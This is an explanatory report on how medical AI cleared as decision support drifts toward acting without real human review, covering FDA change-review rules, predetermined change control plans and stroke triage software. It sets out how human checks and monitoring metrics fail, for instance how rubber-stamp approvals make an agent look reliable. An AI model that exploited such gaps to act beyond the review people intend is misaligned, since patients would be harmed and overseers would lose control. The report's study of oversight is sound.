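# How AI approved as decision support becomes autonomous in use, and when regulators review it again

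## How an approved advisory system can come to act on its own

An advisory system, or decision support system, is software that informs a person's decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag strokes on brain scans, warn of sepsis and suggest insulin doses. In the United States, many need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, while others do not undergo review because a clinician is supposed to check their output. That check can weaken once the product is in use. Autonomy drift is a rise, after approval, in the share of outputs that take effect without independent human judgement. Drift can also occur in an insurer's claims department or with an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer), though in those cases the promise that a person decides may come from a statute, a contract or a company policy.

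A hypothetical hospital buys a tool that reads blood results and recommends a dose of potassium. A doctor has to press "confirm" before the order goes to the pharmacy. The doctors confirm almost every recommendation, and the night staff complain about the clicks. After a year, the IT department changes one default setting so that each order goes through after fifteen minutes unless somebody objects. The model is unchanged and gives the same recommendation for the same patient as it did when the FDA reviewed it. But if no doctor opens the screen overnight, every order the tool recommends now goes to the pharmacy, whereas previously none would have.

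### Four steps of independence

The potassium tool has moved along a four-step scale. The steps are easiest to tell apart by what happens when nobody looks at a case.

| Step | What the software does | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows that potassium is low and falling | Nothing happens |
| Recommending | Proposes a dose and waits for a doctor to confirm it | Nothing happens |
| Acting under supervision | Sends the order, while a doctor can still stop it | The patient gets the dose |
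| Acting alone | Sends the order; doctors see a summary later, if at all | The patient gets the dose |

If nobody responds, the system's output has no effect at the first two steps but takes effect at the last two. An output that takes effect without a person first judging that case is an autonomous action, however the product is labeled.

Other scales divide the same range differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from a system's capability, which is why the potassium tool could move up a level without any change to its model. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has an advisory level at which a clinician must approve each output and the software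 can't change anything by itself. The tool would have left that level on the day the default changed. In August 2026 the FDA floated a four-step scale, described in FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. Engineers tend to speak of a human "in the loop" (approving each action), "on the loop" (watching and stepping in) or "out of the loop".

### Why a nominal check does not settle the matter

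When a doctor presses "confirm" without reading the system's recommendation, the software has acted alone for that patient, even though the log records an approval. A "confirm" button in the workflow diagram is therefore not enough to show that the system only makes recommendations.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommends describing autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for the result. A single label can hide large differences in the last two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds conditions for a human check to work. The overseer must know that overriding is allowed, have trained on cases where the machine was wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits at the moment of decision. Throughput targets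 must not make overriding harmful to the overseer's career. A hospital can have a human in the loop without meeting any of these conditions. The FDA seems aware of the problem. According to the National Law Review, its January 2026 guidance on decision support considers time pressure and the level of automation in assessing whether a clinician can really review a recommendation.

The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, is an obvious measure but on its own a poor guide to whether reviewers are still checking the outputs. A rate of one per cent could mean that the tool is excellent and its reviewers are careful, or that the tool is mediocre and its reviewers have stopped reading. Telling these apart requires a further step, such as auditing a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends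 for this purpose.

### Three routes to autonomy drift

The first route is a software update from the maker. An update can make the system draft an order instead of just showing a message, or send orders it previously only drafted, and the change applies to every customer who installs it. This route produces the most documentation, because the maker has to design, test and release the new version.

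The second runs through the deployer, meaning the hospital, insurer or company that puts the system to use. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that AI decision support alters workflows, decision authority and incentives, and that hospitals should therefore treat it as a problem of organisational design. Modi's concern is burnout among clinicians, but the same three things also determine how much checking gets done. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two common arrangements, in which the clinician either reviews the case before seeing the AI's output or sees the output from the start. A hospital can switch from the first to the second simply by changing when the output appears. The clinician still signs every decision, but no longer has to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Speed also gives people a reason to drop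 checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and repair software, argues that when a machine can fix a flaw in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck and people will remove it.

On the third route, reviewers come to defer to the system without anyone deliberately changing how it is used. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses it alongside two related effects. One is anchoring, where people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own. The other is approval fatigue, where people asked for approval repeatedly stop attending to what they approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found automation bias and complacency in both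 experts and novices, and found that training did little to remove them. Controlled experiments in medicine have had similar results, including one from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

In The Hospitalist's *AI Alerts Versus Clinical Judgment*, a hospital doctor describes how alerts that had once been background support became the starting point. The doctor's first question changed from what might be wrong with the patient to why the alert had gone off. This is one physician's recollection rather than measured data, but it shows how deference to alerts can grow in someone who is still thinking hard about every case.

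Deference to a system also tends to reinforce itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. They wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents consists of users' own reports, but the automation research it draws on is decades old.

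In practice the routes combine. For example, a deployer sets a staff target that leaves less time per case, reviewers begin to approve outputs with little scrutiny, and the override rate falls. The maker then cites the low rate as a reason to drop the confirmation step from the next version, even though the rate fell because reviewers had stopped checking carefully.

### Accuracy can drift too

Performance drift, a change over time in how accurate a model's outputs are, is a much better studied problem. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the views of a working group at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in Britain. They distinguish three kinds of drift. In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs, *P*(*X*), changes; in target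 drift, the frequency of the outcome, *P*(*y*), changes; in concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome, *P*(*y*|*X*), changes. In one of their examples, a software update to a mammography machine slightly altered the images, and the rate at which an AI breast screening system would have recalled women for further tests tripled, although the AI model had not changed.

A little arithmetic separates this from autonomy drift. Suppose a tool issues *N* outputs a month and a fraction *e* of them are wrong. Reviewers genuinely judge a fraction *j* of all cases, and when they do judge a wrong output they catch it with probability *c*. If errors fall evenly across judged and unjudged cases, the number of wrong outputs that take effect is

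*N* × *e* × (1 − *j* × *c*).

Suppose the potassium tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an attentive doctor catches four errors in five. If doctors judge 90 per cent of cases, 14 wrong doses reach patients. If they judge only 20 per cent, 42 do, three times as many, although the model is still 95 per cent accurate. This is the effect of autonomy drift, which lowers *j*, the share of cases doctors judge, whereas performance drift raises *e*, the model's error rate. If Bainbridge was right, autonomy drift also lowers *c*, the share of errors doctors catch in the cases they judge, because doctors who rarely judge cases get worse at it.

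The metrics that Rotalinti and colleagues list for detecting drift compare distributions of inputs and outcomes or score the model's accuracy, so a monitor built on them would have shown nothing unusual in the month when harm tripled. Inattentive review also makes model failures harder to catch, because attentive reviewers are among the few people in a position to notice them.

### What the FDA approves

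The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and its *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the main routes to market. In a 510(k), the usual route for moderate-risk devices, the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use and technology to one already on the market, called the predicate, using performance tests where needed. De Novo is for new kinds of device that have no predicate, if the FDA can manage their risks with its ordinary controls. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk class and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Only a PMA formally ends in "approval", while a 510(k) ends in "clearance", but people commonly use "approval" for all three.

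Nearly all medical AI takes the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through PMA. Study details were available for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. A device may also only loosely resemble its predicate. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined 27 AI devices for intensive care in the United States. Of these, 24 had come through 510(k), and three of those had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. Evidence of this sort can show how well a model reads a scan, but it will rarely show how staff on a ward behave after two years with the tool.

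Regulators permit a device for its intended use, the general purpose for which the maker offers it. The federal rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent includes claims, advertising and statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. However, a device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that clinicians are using it in an unapproved way.

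That exception protects off-label use, in which a clinician uses a legally marketed device for a purpose its label does not cover. The United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) preserves a practitioner's authority to use such a device "for any condition or disease" within a genuine relationship with a patient. Applying the potassium tool's recommendation to a child, when the label covers adults, would be off-label use, but it would not be autonomy drift if a doctor weighed the dose. Autonomy drift can also occur without off-label use, when the patient and condition match the label but no doctor weighs the dose. The statute fits this second case badly because it concerns a practitioner treating a patient, not an IT department changing a default for the whole hospital.

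In planned automation, someone decides in advance to remove the human check, gathers evidence that the system can work without it, and obtains any permission the change requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a version of this for AI agents, in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Planned automation and drift can leave the same share of outputs unjudged, but in planned automation the approval is updated to match the practice. However, if developers measure reliability by how often users approve an agent's outputs, a user who approves them without reading will make the agent look ready for more autonomy.

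### Who has duties afterwards, and what they would notice

After approval, makers, hospitals and clinicians have different duties. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker within ten working days, and serious injuries to the maker. They may report malfunctions but are not required to. The clinician is responsible for the decision about the patient, and the FDA regulates the device but not the practice of medicine. Drawing on an argument by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI that prescribes drugs, argues that the clinician's authority over the decision keeps someone accountable while a system only advises,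 and that autonomy removes this authority by design.

On the American rules alone, the maker's route should be the most visible of the three to regulators, because a new version comes from the firm whose intent defines the intended use. The deployer's route is less clear. The maker's knowledge of what hospitals do is not enough by itself to change the intended use, but design counts as evidence of intent, and a switch for automatic execution is part of the design. Deference among reviewers changes neither the product nor its settings. The reporting duties begin with a death, an injury or a malfunction, so they do not cover a doctor who has stopped reading the screen until a patient is harmed.

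## FDA rules on when a changed device needs a new review

A maker that changes a device already on sale must decide whether to go back to the FDA before releasing the new version. For most devices, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. The maker can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. This rule covers devices cleared through a 510(k) and De Novo devices that aren't exempt. The rule for PMA devices is stricter. Any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the original application, with some exceptions.

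The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains, in nonbinding guidance, how the agency expects makers to apply this test to software. The test covers improvements as well as deteriorations, so a change intended to make a device significantly safer probably needs a new 510(k) too. If a maker's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker has to submit a new 510(k) even if the device passes every routine test.

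The maker itself decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). If it decides against one, it records its reasons in a file, which an FDA inspector can ask to see. Unless an inspector does, the FDA may learn of the change only when the maker next submits a 510(k), which should also describe earlier changes. Makers and the FDA have long disagreed about which changes need a new submission. According to the National Law Review, draft guidance the FDA issued in 2011 met so much opposition that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again. The question matters to makers partly because a new submission means paperwork and delay. The FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that a maker can't amend an existing 510(k) and has to submit a new one, although a shorter form is available for some changes that don't affect the intended use or basic technology.

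### The questions for a software change

The 2017 guidance lists a short series of questions for the maker to answer. Suppose the maker of the potassium tool, rather than the hospital, removes the confirm step, so every recommended dose goes straight to the pharmacy.

| Question | New 510(k) likely? | The potassium tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the change only to strengthen cybersecurity? | If yes, no | No, so go on |
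| 2. Does it only restore the device to its cleared specification? | If yes, no | No, so go on |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control? | If yes, yes | Probably yes: a wrong dose can reach a patient unseen |
| 3b. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | If yes, yes | Yes, if the doctor's confirmation was a safeguard |
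| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | If yes, yes | Probably yes: the tool now places orders |

Significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs medical treatment. An overdose of potassium can stop the heart, so the maker would very probably need a new 510(k).

An example in the guidance supports this reading. A laboratory analyser sometimes received samples whose ID codes contained invalid characters, and an operator had to check whether a result belonged to such a sample. The maker automated the check, so that the software withheld the result, warned the operator and logged the event. The manual method had been adequate and the new one was meant as an improvement, but the FDA concludes that the maker needs a new 510(k), because the change altered a safeguard by "automating a previously manual process" and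 a failure could lead to lost or incorrect test results. By the same reasoning, removing a human check should also require a new review.

Two examples about a surgical robot show that the way a maker saves its users trouble can affect whether the change needs a new review. The robot halts when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount, and some of these stops are false alarms. In one example, the maker lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. The maker's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because the cleared limit was a safeguard. In the other, the maker leaves the limit alone and calculates the movement more accurately, which does not trigger question 3b. The maker of the potassium tool could similarly spare doctors some clicks either by improving the tool's recommendations so that they need fewer warnings,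 or by letting orders through without a click.

A maker might also argue that the confirm step is useless because doctors confirm everything anyway. The guidance has an example that looks similar, in which the maker of a brain monitor removes a reading from the display because a survey found that customers did not use it in their decisions. The FDA finds no new risk under question 3a. But that reading was one of several sources of information for the neurologist. The confirm step is what stops a wrong dose, and patients may still need that protection even if doctors have stopped using it.

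The guidance also makes it harder to remove a check in small steps. A maker has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared or authorised, rather than with the previous version. Suppose one update shortens the potassium tool's warning, the next preselects "confirm", and a third sends the order after fifteen minutes. Each change may look minor on its own, but the maker has to compare their combined effect with the FDA-reviewed version, in which a doctor saw the full warning and made a choice.

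A weak point is the maker's risk management file, which lists hazards and the safeguards against them. If the file names the doctor's judgement as a safeguard, a change that weakens that safeguard falls under question 3b. But a maker that thought of the confirm button as a convenience may treat a redesign of the screen as cosmetic. The FDA says that changes to the "human factors" of the user interface may need a new 510(k), but the maker decides whether a particular redesign does. Some decision support software falls outside device regulation, so it has no cleared version to compare changes against.

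### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Makers retrain AI models often, and a separate submission for each significant retraining would be slow. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A PCCP lists the changes a maker plans to make to a device, with the methods and pass marks for testing them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without another submission.

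The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (PCCP) (2024) sets out what the agency wants from AI makers. The FDA issued a new version on 18 August 2025 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The new version has the same three-part plan. It also covers when a change still needs a new submission, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In a webinar, the FDA official Jessica Paulsen called the PCCP "a fully optional mechanism" (transcript in FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). Britain's regulator, the MHRA, also supports such plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that British rules do not yet formally provide for them.

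The plan begins with a description of the planned modifications. Suppose the maker of the potassium tool wants to retrain its model once a year on results from more hospitals, to reduce wrong recommendations from 5 per cent to 4. The maker would describe that change and the performance it expects. It would also state whether software or a person makes the update, whether every hospital gets the same version, and how often updates will come. The FDA advises makers to list only a few modifications, each specific enough to test. Suitable modifications include better accuracy on the same kind of data, compatibility with new scanners or sensors, and better performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

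Next comes the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four parts:

- Data management covers where new data will come from and how the maker will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining covers what prompts a new round of training and which parts of the model it may alter.
- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical analysis and the pass marks.
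- Update procedures cover installation, notices to users, monitoring afterwards and any plan for going back to an earlier version.

To pass, the potassium tool might need an error rate of 4 per cent or less at hospitals that supplied no training data, with no increase in overdoses. The maker has to set that figure before it sees the results.

The last part is the impact assessment. In slides for the same webinar, the FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) list what it should contain. The maker should compare the device with each modification alone to the unmodified device, discuss the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explain how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe. The maker should also consider how the modifications affect one another and what they do together. For example, a retrained model might be harmless by itself but not in combination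 with a new blood analyser that reads slightly high.

Under the statute, every modification made through a PCCP has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally wants modifications to stay within the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is meant for, because it would find most changes to those hard to assess in advance. It allows for a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the product.

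Whether a maker can add autonomy through a PCCP depends partly on how the device's intended use is worded. If the potassium tool's intended use is to recommend a dose to a clinician, a version that places the order itself falls outside that use, and the maker can't add it through a PCCP. If the FDA had cleared the tool for a vaguer use, such as "managing potassium levels", the maker could argue that automatic ordering fell within it. The maker would still have to list automatic ordering as a modification and persuade the FDA that the protocol could test it properly. The FDA can refuse, and it notes that some modifications may be unsuitable for a PCCP on any device.

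The FDA considers a maker to have deviated from the plan if it releases a listed change without following the protocol, or releases a model that misses its pass mark. The maker will probably need a new submission before it can release the change. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship between states, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. A maker can skip a listed change, or send the FDA a new submission for it instead, without deviating from the plan.

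The protocol should also cover monitoring after an update, and the December 2024 text suggests nine questions for this, on topics such as adverse events, changes in performance and misdiagnoses. None of them is about how often clinicians reject or change the output, so a maker could answer all nine and still not notice that doctors had stopped checking it.

### Three hypothetical devices

The same text gives several hypothetical examples. One is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its PCCP allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the model still detects instability about as well as before. In one scenario, the maker does this and needs no new submission. In another, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants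 to add this claim to the indications for use. This requires a new submission because the PCCP contained no methods for testing predictions.

The alarm's error rates hadn't changed in the second scenario, so a review based on accuracy alone would have missed the new function. However, the maker wants to advertise that function. The example doesn't cover what would happen if the maker released the model without mentioning the new function and nurses worked out that the software could warn them early.

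Another device analyses pictures of skin lesions to help primary care providers diagnose them. Its PCCP lets the maker extend the software to smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two such phones without a new submission, but needs one to add a heat-sensing camera, which the plan did not mention. The maker also needs a new submission for a version that patients use themselves, which analyses the lesion and, depending on the result, directs them to a dermatologist. The FDA finds that this version brings "many new, unconsidered risks".

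The patient-facing version is the closest of these cases to autonomy drift. The model could be identical in both versions, but a provider no longer looks at the lesion before the patient acts on the result. If the software wrongly finds nothing suspicious, the patient may stay home, where no provider can correct the mistake. The FDA treats removing the provider as a significant change even though the software still only gives advice.

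The ventilator software recommends settings, which a healthcare provider can then program into the machine. Its PCCP lets the maker retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, and tailor it to individual sites. The guidance gives two scenarios:

- The maker retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. It can release the update at the sites concerned without a new submission.
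- The maker carries out the same planned retraining but has to use a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer) from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission, although the plan listed the change.

Neither scenario covers software that sets the ventilator itself. Under the rules above, that change should need a new submission. The PCCP lists only retraining, so the maker has to go back to the ordinary test for changes. A wrong volume of air can injure the lungs, and until now a clinician could catch a bad recommendation while entering it. The change alters that safeguard, as in the laboratory analyser example, and gives the software a new clinical function. The intended use also appears to have changed, from recommending settings to controlling a machine that keeps the patient alive. If so, the maker couldn't have included the change in a PCCP.

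The FDA does not rule out a PCCP for software that acts automatically. Another example in the guidance is an ultrasound system that "automatically adjusts parameters in the device acquisition system" during a scan, and its PCCP permits retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately. But the system already had that automatic function when the FDA first reviewed it, and the plan does not give the software anything more to control. The modification to the ventilator software, by contrast, would introduce automatic control.

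A smaller change would be harder to classify. Suppose the maker adds an "accept all" button that sends every recommended setting to the ventilator after one tap. The maker might say that the software still only recommends, because a clinician approves the settings. But the button lets the clinician approve all six settings without looking at each one, as they had to when typing them in. The sensible reading is that this weakens a safeguard, so the maker should submit a new 510(k). The maker could still decide not to submit one if its risk file never mentioned typing as a safeguard, and the FDA might not see its reasoning until an inspection.

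### Where the duties stop

All these duties fall on a firm that changes a device it sells. A hospital that tells its staff to enter the recommended ventilator settings without reviewing them has not modified the device, and it holds no 510(k) for it. The same is true when clinicians stop reviewing the settings of their own accord.

The potassium tool's fifteen-minute setting is a mixed case because the maker supplied it and the hospital switched it on. If the version the FDA cleared already included the setting, the agency had a chance to examine it, and the hospital is using the device as cleared. If the maker added it in a later update, the maker should have gone through the 2017 questions then. Either way, any review takes place when the maker supplies the setting. A hundred hospitals could leave it off for two years and then use it to send every overnight order without prompting another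 review.

Two limits on the FDA's authority introduced earlier reinforce this gap. 21 USC 396 protects off-label use, and 21 CFR 801.4 makes an exception for makers that merely know of an unapproved use.

There are good reasons for both limits. Doctors often treat patients who were left out of a device's studies, such as children or people with rare diseases, and those patients would suffer if every off-label use needed federal permission. The FDA reviews products and has no staff in hospitals to judge individual treatment decisions, which state licensing boards, hospitals and the courts oversee. Hospitals also change their routines constantly, and a rule requiring FDA review of every change would cover those that add a check as well as those that remove one.

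The rule on knowledge protects makers from being held responsible for how their customers choose to use a device. Without it, a maker that learned of an unapproved use might have to seek new permission or stop selling a device that other patients needed. Makers would also have a reason not to study their usage logs, because discovering that doctors were confirming doses without reading them could create a new intended use.

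Under these rules, a maker can know that doctors barely check its tool's recommendations and still have no duty to seek a new review. Its logs might show that doctors at one hospital confirm each potassium dose within a second, day and night. Unless the maker has encouraged this, for instance by advertising how little time the tool takes, it can argue that it merely knows about the practice. In the earlier example, reduced checking tripled the number of wrong doses, and even that would not have required anyone to submit anything to the FDA.

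The rules can make it harder to repair a safeguard than to abandon it. Suppose the maker responds to those logs with an update that requires doctors to enter their own dose before they see the tool's. The FDA says a maker probably doesn't need a new 510(k) to strengthen a safeguard that already works, but probably does need one for a change meant to significantly reduce a known risk. This update would probably need one, because the safeguard had stopped working. The maker would then have to wait for clearance before it could restore the doctor's judgement, even though the hospital had been free to stop relying on that judgement immediately.

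## Stroke triage software used as a diagnosis

A large vessel occlusion (LVO) is a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain and a common cause of stroke. Specialists can often remove the clot through a catheter, an operation called thrombectomy, but brain cells die while the patient waits. Doctors find the blockage with a CT angiogram, a scan in which injected dye shows the arteries. Ordinarily a radiologist reads the scan, then phones a specialist. Since 2018 the FDA has authorised software that shortens the wait by alerting the specialist directly. In 2022 the FDA warned that clinicians might be treating the software's output as a diagnosis. The rules on modified devices do not cover this change in use.

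### What the FDA authorised

The first of these products was ContaCT, made by Viz.ai and later renamed Viz LVO. The FDA authorised it in February 2018 through the De Novo route. The FDA said then that this also created a new class of device, so later triage products could use the 510(k) route. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* counted 29 authorised stroke triage devices by 2024. Ten could look for LVOs, and most of the others looked for bleeding in the brain.

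ContaCT receives a copy of each scan, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye stops short of a fixed threshold, the software sends an alert to a specialist's phone with a compressed preview of the images. The specialist is supposed to open the full images on a diagnostic workstation. Some similar products also move the suspect scan up the radiologist's list. None of these products is allowed to remove a scan from that list, so a radiologist should still read every scan.

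Viz.ai tested the software on 300 past scans from two American sites, about half of which showed an LVO. The software flagged 87.8 per cent of the scans with an LVO (its sensitivity) and left 89.6 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). In 44 cases with usable records, the alert took seven minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes for the radiologist's call. Viz.ai did not test how well clinicians read scans with the software's help, because the software only sent notifications.

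The FDA reasoned in its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018), that a false alarm would take a little of a specialist's time. If the software missed a blockage, no alert would go out, but the radiologist would read the scan as usual, "so there is no risk compared to standard of care". The software missed about one blockage in eight, which was acceptable only if radiologists kept reading every scan as carefully and promptly as before. In the formula from the first section, the FDA assumed that *j*, the share of cases a person judges, would stay at 1.

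The agency foresaw that clinicians might use the alerts for diagnosis. It listed this among the device's minor risks and relied on testing and labelling to control it. Testing an algorithm does little to change how people use it, so in practice this safeguard depended on the label.

### How a missing alert becomes a negative result

Stroke triage software sits at the lowest step of the four-step scale of independence, informing, where nothing happens if nobody looks. But a patient with a blocked artery is in danger if nothing happens. A specialist who gets no alert may assume that the arteries are clear and turn to other patients, in which case the software has in effect made a diagnosis.

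Fast phone alerts make it easier to use triage software for diagnosis. The American College of Radiology (ACR) warned in July 2023 that these alerts could bypass the radiologist who would otherwise check the result. It added that clinicians could mistake a triage result for a diagnosis because they saw little or no warning that it was for triage only. The ACR thought this was most likely where no expert radiologist was available to read the scan in real time. Radiologists have a professional interest in staying involved, but the FDA raised much the same concern.

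Time pressure adds to the problem. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing very quickly. He described how hard it is to trace tiny branching arteries from one image to the next, particularly on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. The specialists who receive the alerts know the brain's arteries well, but he said they may not study CT images as closely as the images they take while operating.

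The accuracy figures also make silence look more trustworthy than it is. In May 2026 the FDA cleared Aidoc's triage tool for a type of CT angiogram that captures the arteries at several moments. According to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), its sensitivity on these scans was 81.4 per cent and its specificity 85.5 per cent. Suppose that one scan in ten shows a blockage, which is the proportion the maker's other figures imply. Out of 1,000 scans:

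| | Blockage | No blockage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 81 | 130 | 211 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 770 | 789 |

Almost 98 per cent of unflagged scans are clear, so a doctor who assumed they all were would rarely see a mistake, but would still miss 19 of the 100 blockages. More than half the alerts are false, so staff learn from experience to double-check flagged scans but have little reason to double-check the others.

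### The FDA's letter of April 2022

By April 2022 more than 1,000 hospitals were using Viz.ai's platform, according to Fierce Biotech. On 11 April the agency sent health care providers a letter, the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). According to the letter, evidence from everyday practice suggested that providers might not know what the software was meant for. If providers relied on the software for diagnosis, or for arteries it was not designed to examine, they could miss or delay a diagnosis, and patients could be injured or die. The FDA made five recommendations:

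- Treat the software as a way of flagging suspect scans, and never as a replacement for an imaging physician's reading.
- Remember that it cannot rule out an LVO, so an unflagged scan may still show one.
- Recognise that it can improve workflow when used for triage and prioritisation.
- Recognise that it takes no scan out of the reading queue, and that a physician still reads the unflagged ones.
- Know which arteries the product was designed and tested to examine, and check the labelling or ask the maker if unsure.

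In its letter, the FDA cautiously raised a concern that providers misunderstood what the software was for. It did not describe the information behind that concern, or say how many hospitals were involved, how many scans had gone unread or whether any patient had been harmed. The ACR was also cautious, writing that use in "some practice settings" might affect decisions in ways the FDA had not cleared. It is reasonable to infer that some clinicians changed a patient's care because of a missing alert, but no public figure shows how often.

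### The study added in 2023

On 26 July 2023 the FDA added a study to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. The FDA had funded this study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023), and FDA researchers took part. The study looked back at consecutive emergency stroke scans from two hospitals, each using a different product, and compared the software's results with the original radiology reports. There were 704 cases at hospital A and 642 at hospital B.

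The answer depended heavily on which arteries they counted. The internal carotid artery carries blood up the neck into the head, where the middle cerebral artery branches off it. M1 is the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, and M2 is the set of smaller branches it then divides into.

| Sensitivity | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's figure | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
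| The same, plus M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All proximal vessels studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

In the carotid and M1 segments, the product at hospital A fell well short of its maker's figure, while the one at hospital B slightly exceeded its own maker's figure. The much larger drop further down the table occurred because makers had designed these tools mainly for those segments. The last row adds arteries at the front and back of the brain, including the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The maker of hospital B's product had not specified which arteries its figure covered, so a specialist there could easily have thought the software covered more than it did.

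The software also produced no result for 79 cases at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. A clinician waiting for an alert may not be able to tell whether the software found nothing or could not process the scan.

Kunst and colleagues measured the software's accuracy but not how clinicians used its results, so the study can't show how many clinicians treated the lack of an alert as an all-clear. Any who did would have risked overlooking a blockage, because the software missed about four in ten at both hospitals when all the studied arteries were included. The true miss rate could be higher, because the study could not count blockages that the radiologist also missed.

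### Use and accuracy since 2025

Newer products cover more arteries. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Rapid VO, from the maker of RapidAI's stroke software, for the carotid, M1, M2 and basilar arteries (FDA, 2026). In the maker's test on 282 scans, it found 95.6 per cent of blockages overall, including 22 of 23 in M2 but only 16 of 19 in the basilar artery, where there were too few cases for a precise estimate. The maker left scans with severely narrowed arteries out of this main analysis and reported them separately, with a sensitivity of 86.9 per cent. The results at hospital A are a reason to be cautious about applying any maker's figures to ordinary practice.

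Use of AI stroke software is still spreading. Schlenker (2026) reported in September, in *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*, that the American hospital group OSF HealthCare was extending it to all its hospitals. Hospitals have good reasons to want it. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions*, a 2026 review, cites a trial that randomised groups of patients rather than individuals and found shorter treatment delays with automated LVO detection. Radiologists miss blockages too, and an alert can prompt a second look.

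The best recent evidence on whether doctors defer to these tools comes from *CATalyze-AI* (2026), a study of a stroke network in which smaller hospitals refer patients to a larger one. The software rated each scan as having a high or low probability of LVO. Of 54 patients whose CT angiograms had a low rating, 14 had a thrombectomy anyway, and of 54 with a high rating, 18 did not. The tool did not shorten the time doctors took to decide on a transfer. Doctors in this network evidently did not always follow the rating. However, the figures can't show whether any patients with a low rating had a blockage that nobody found, and one network's staff may not be typical.

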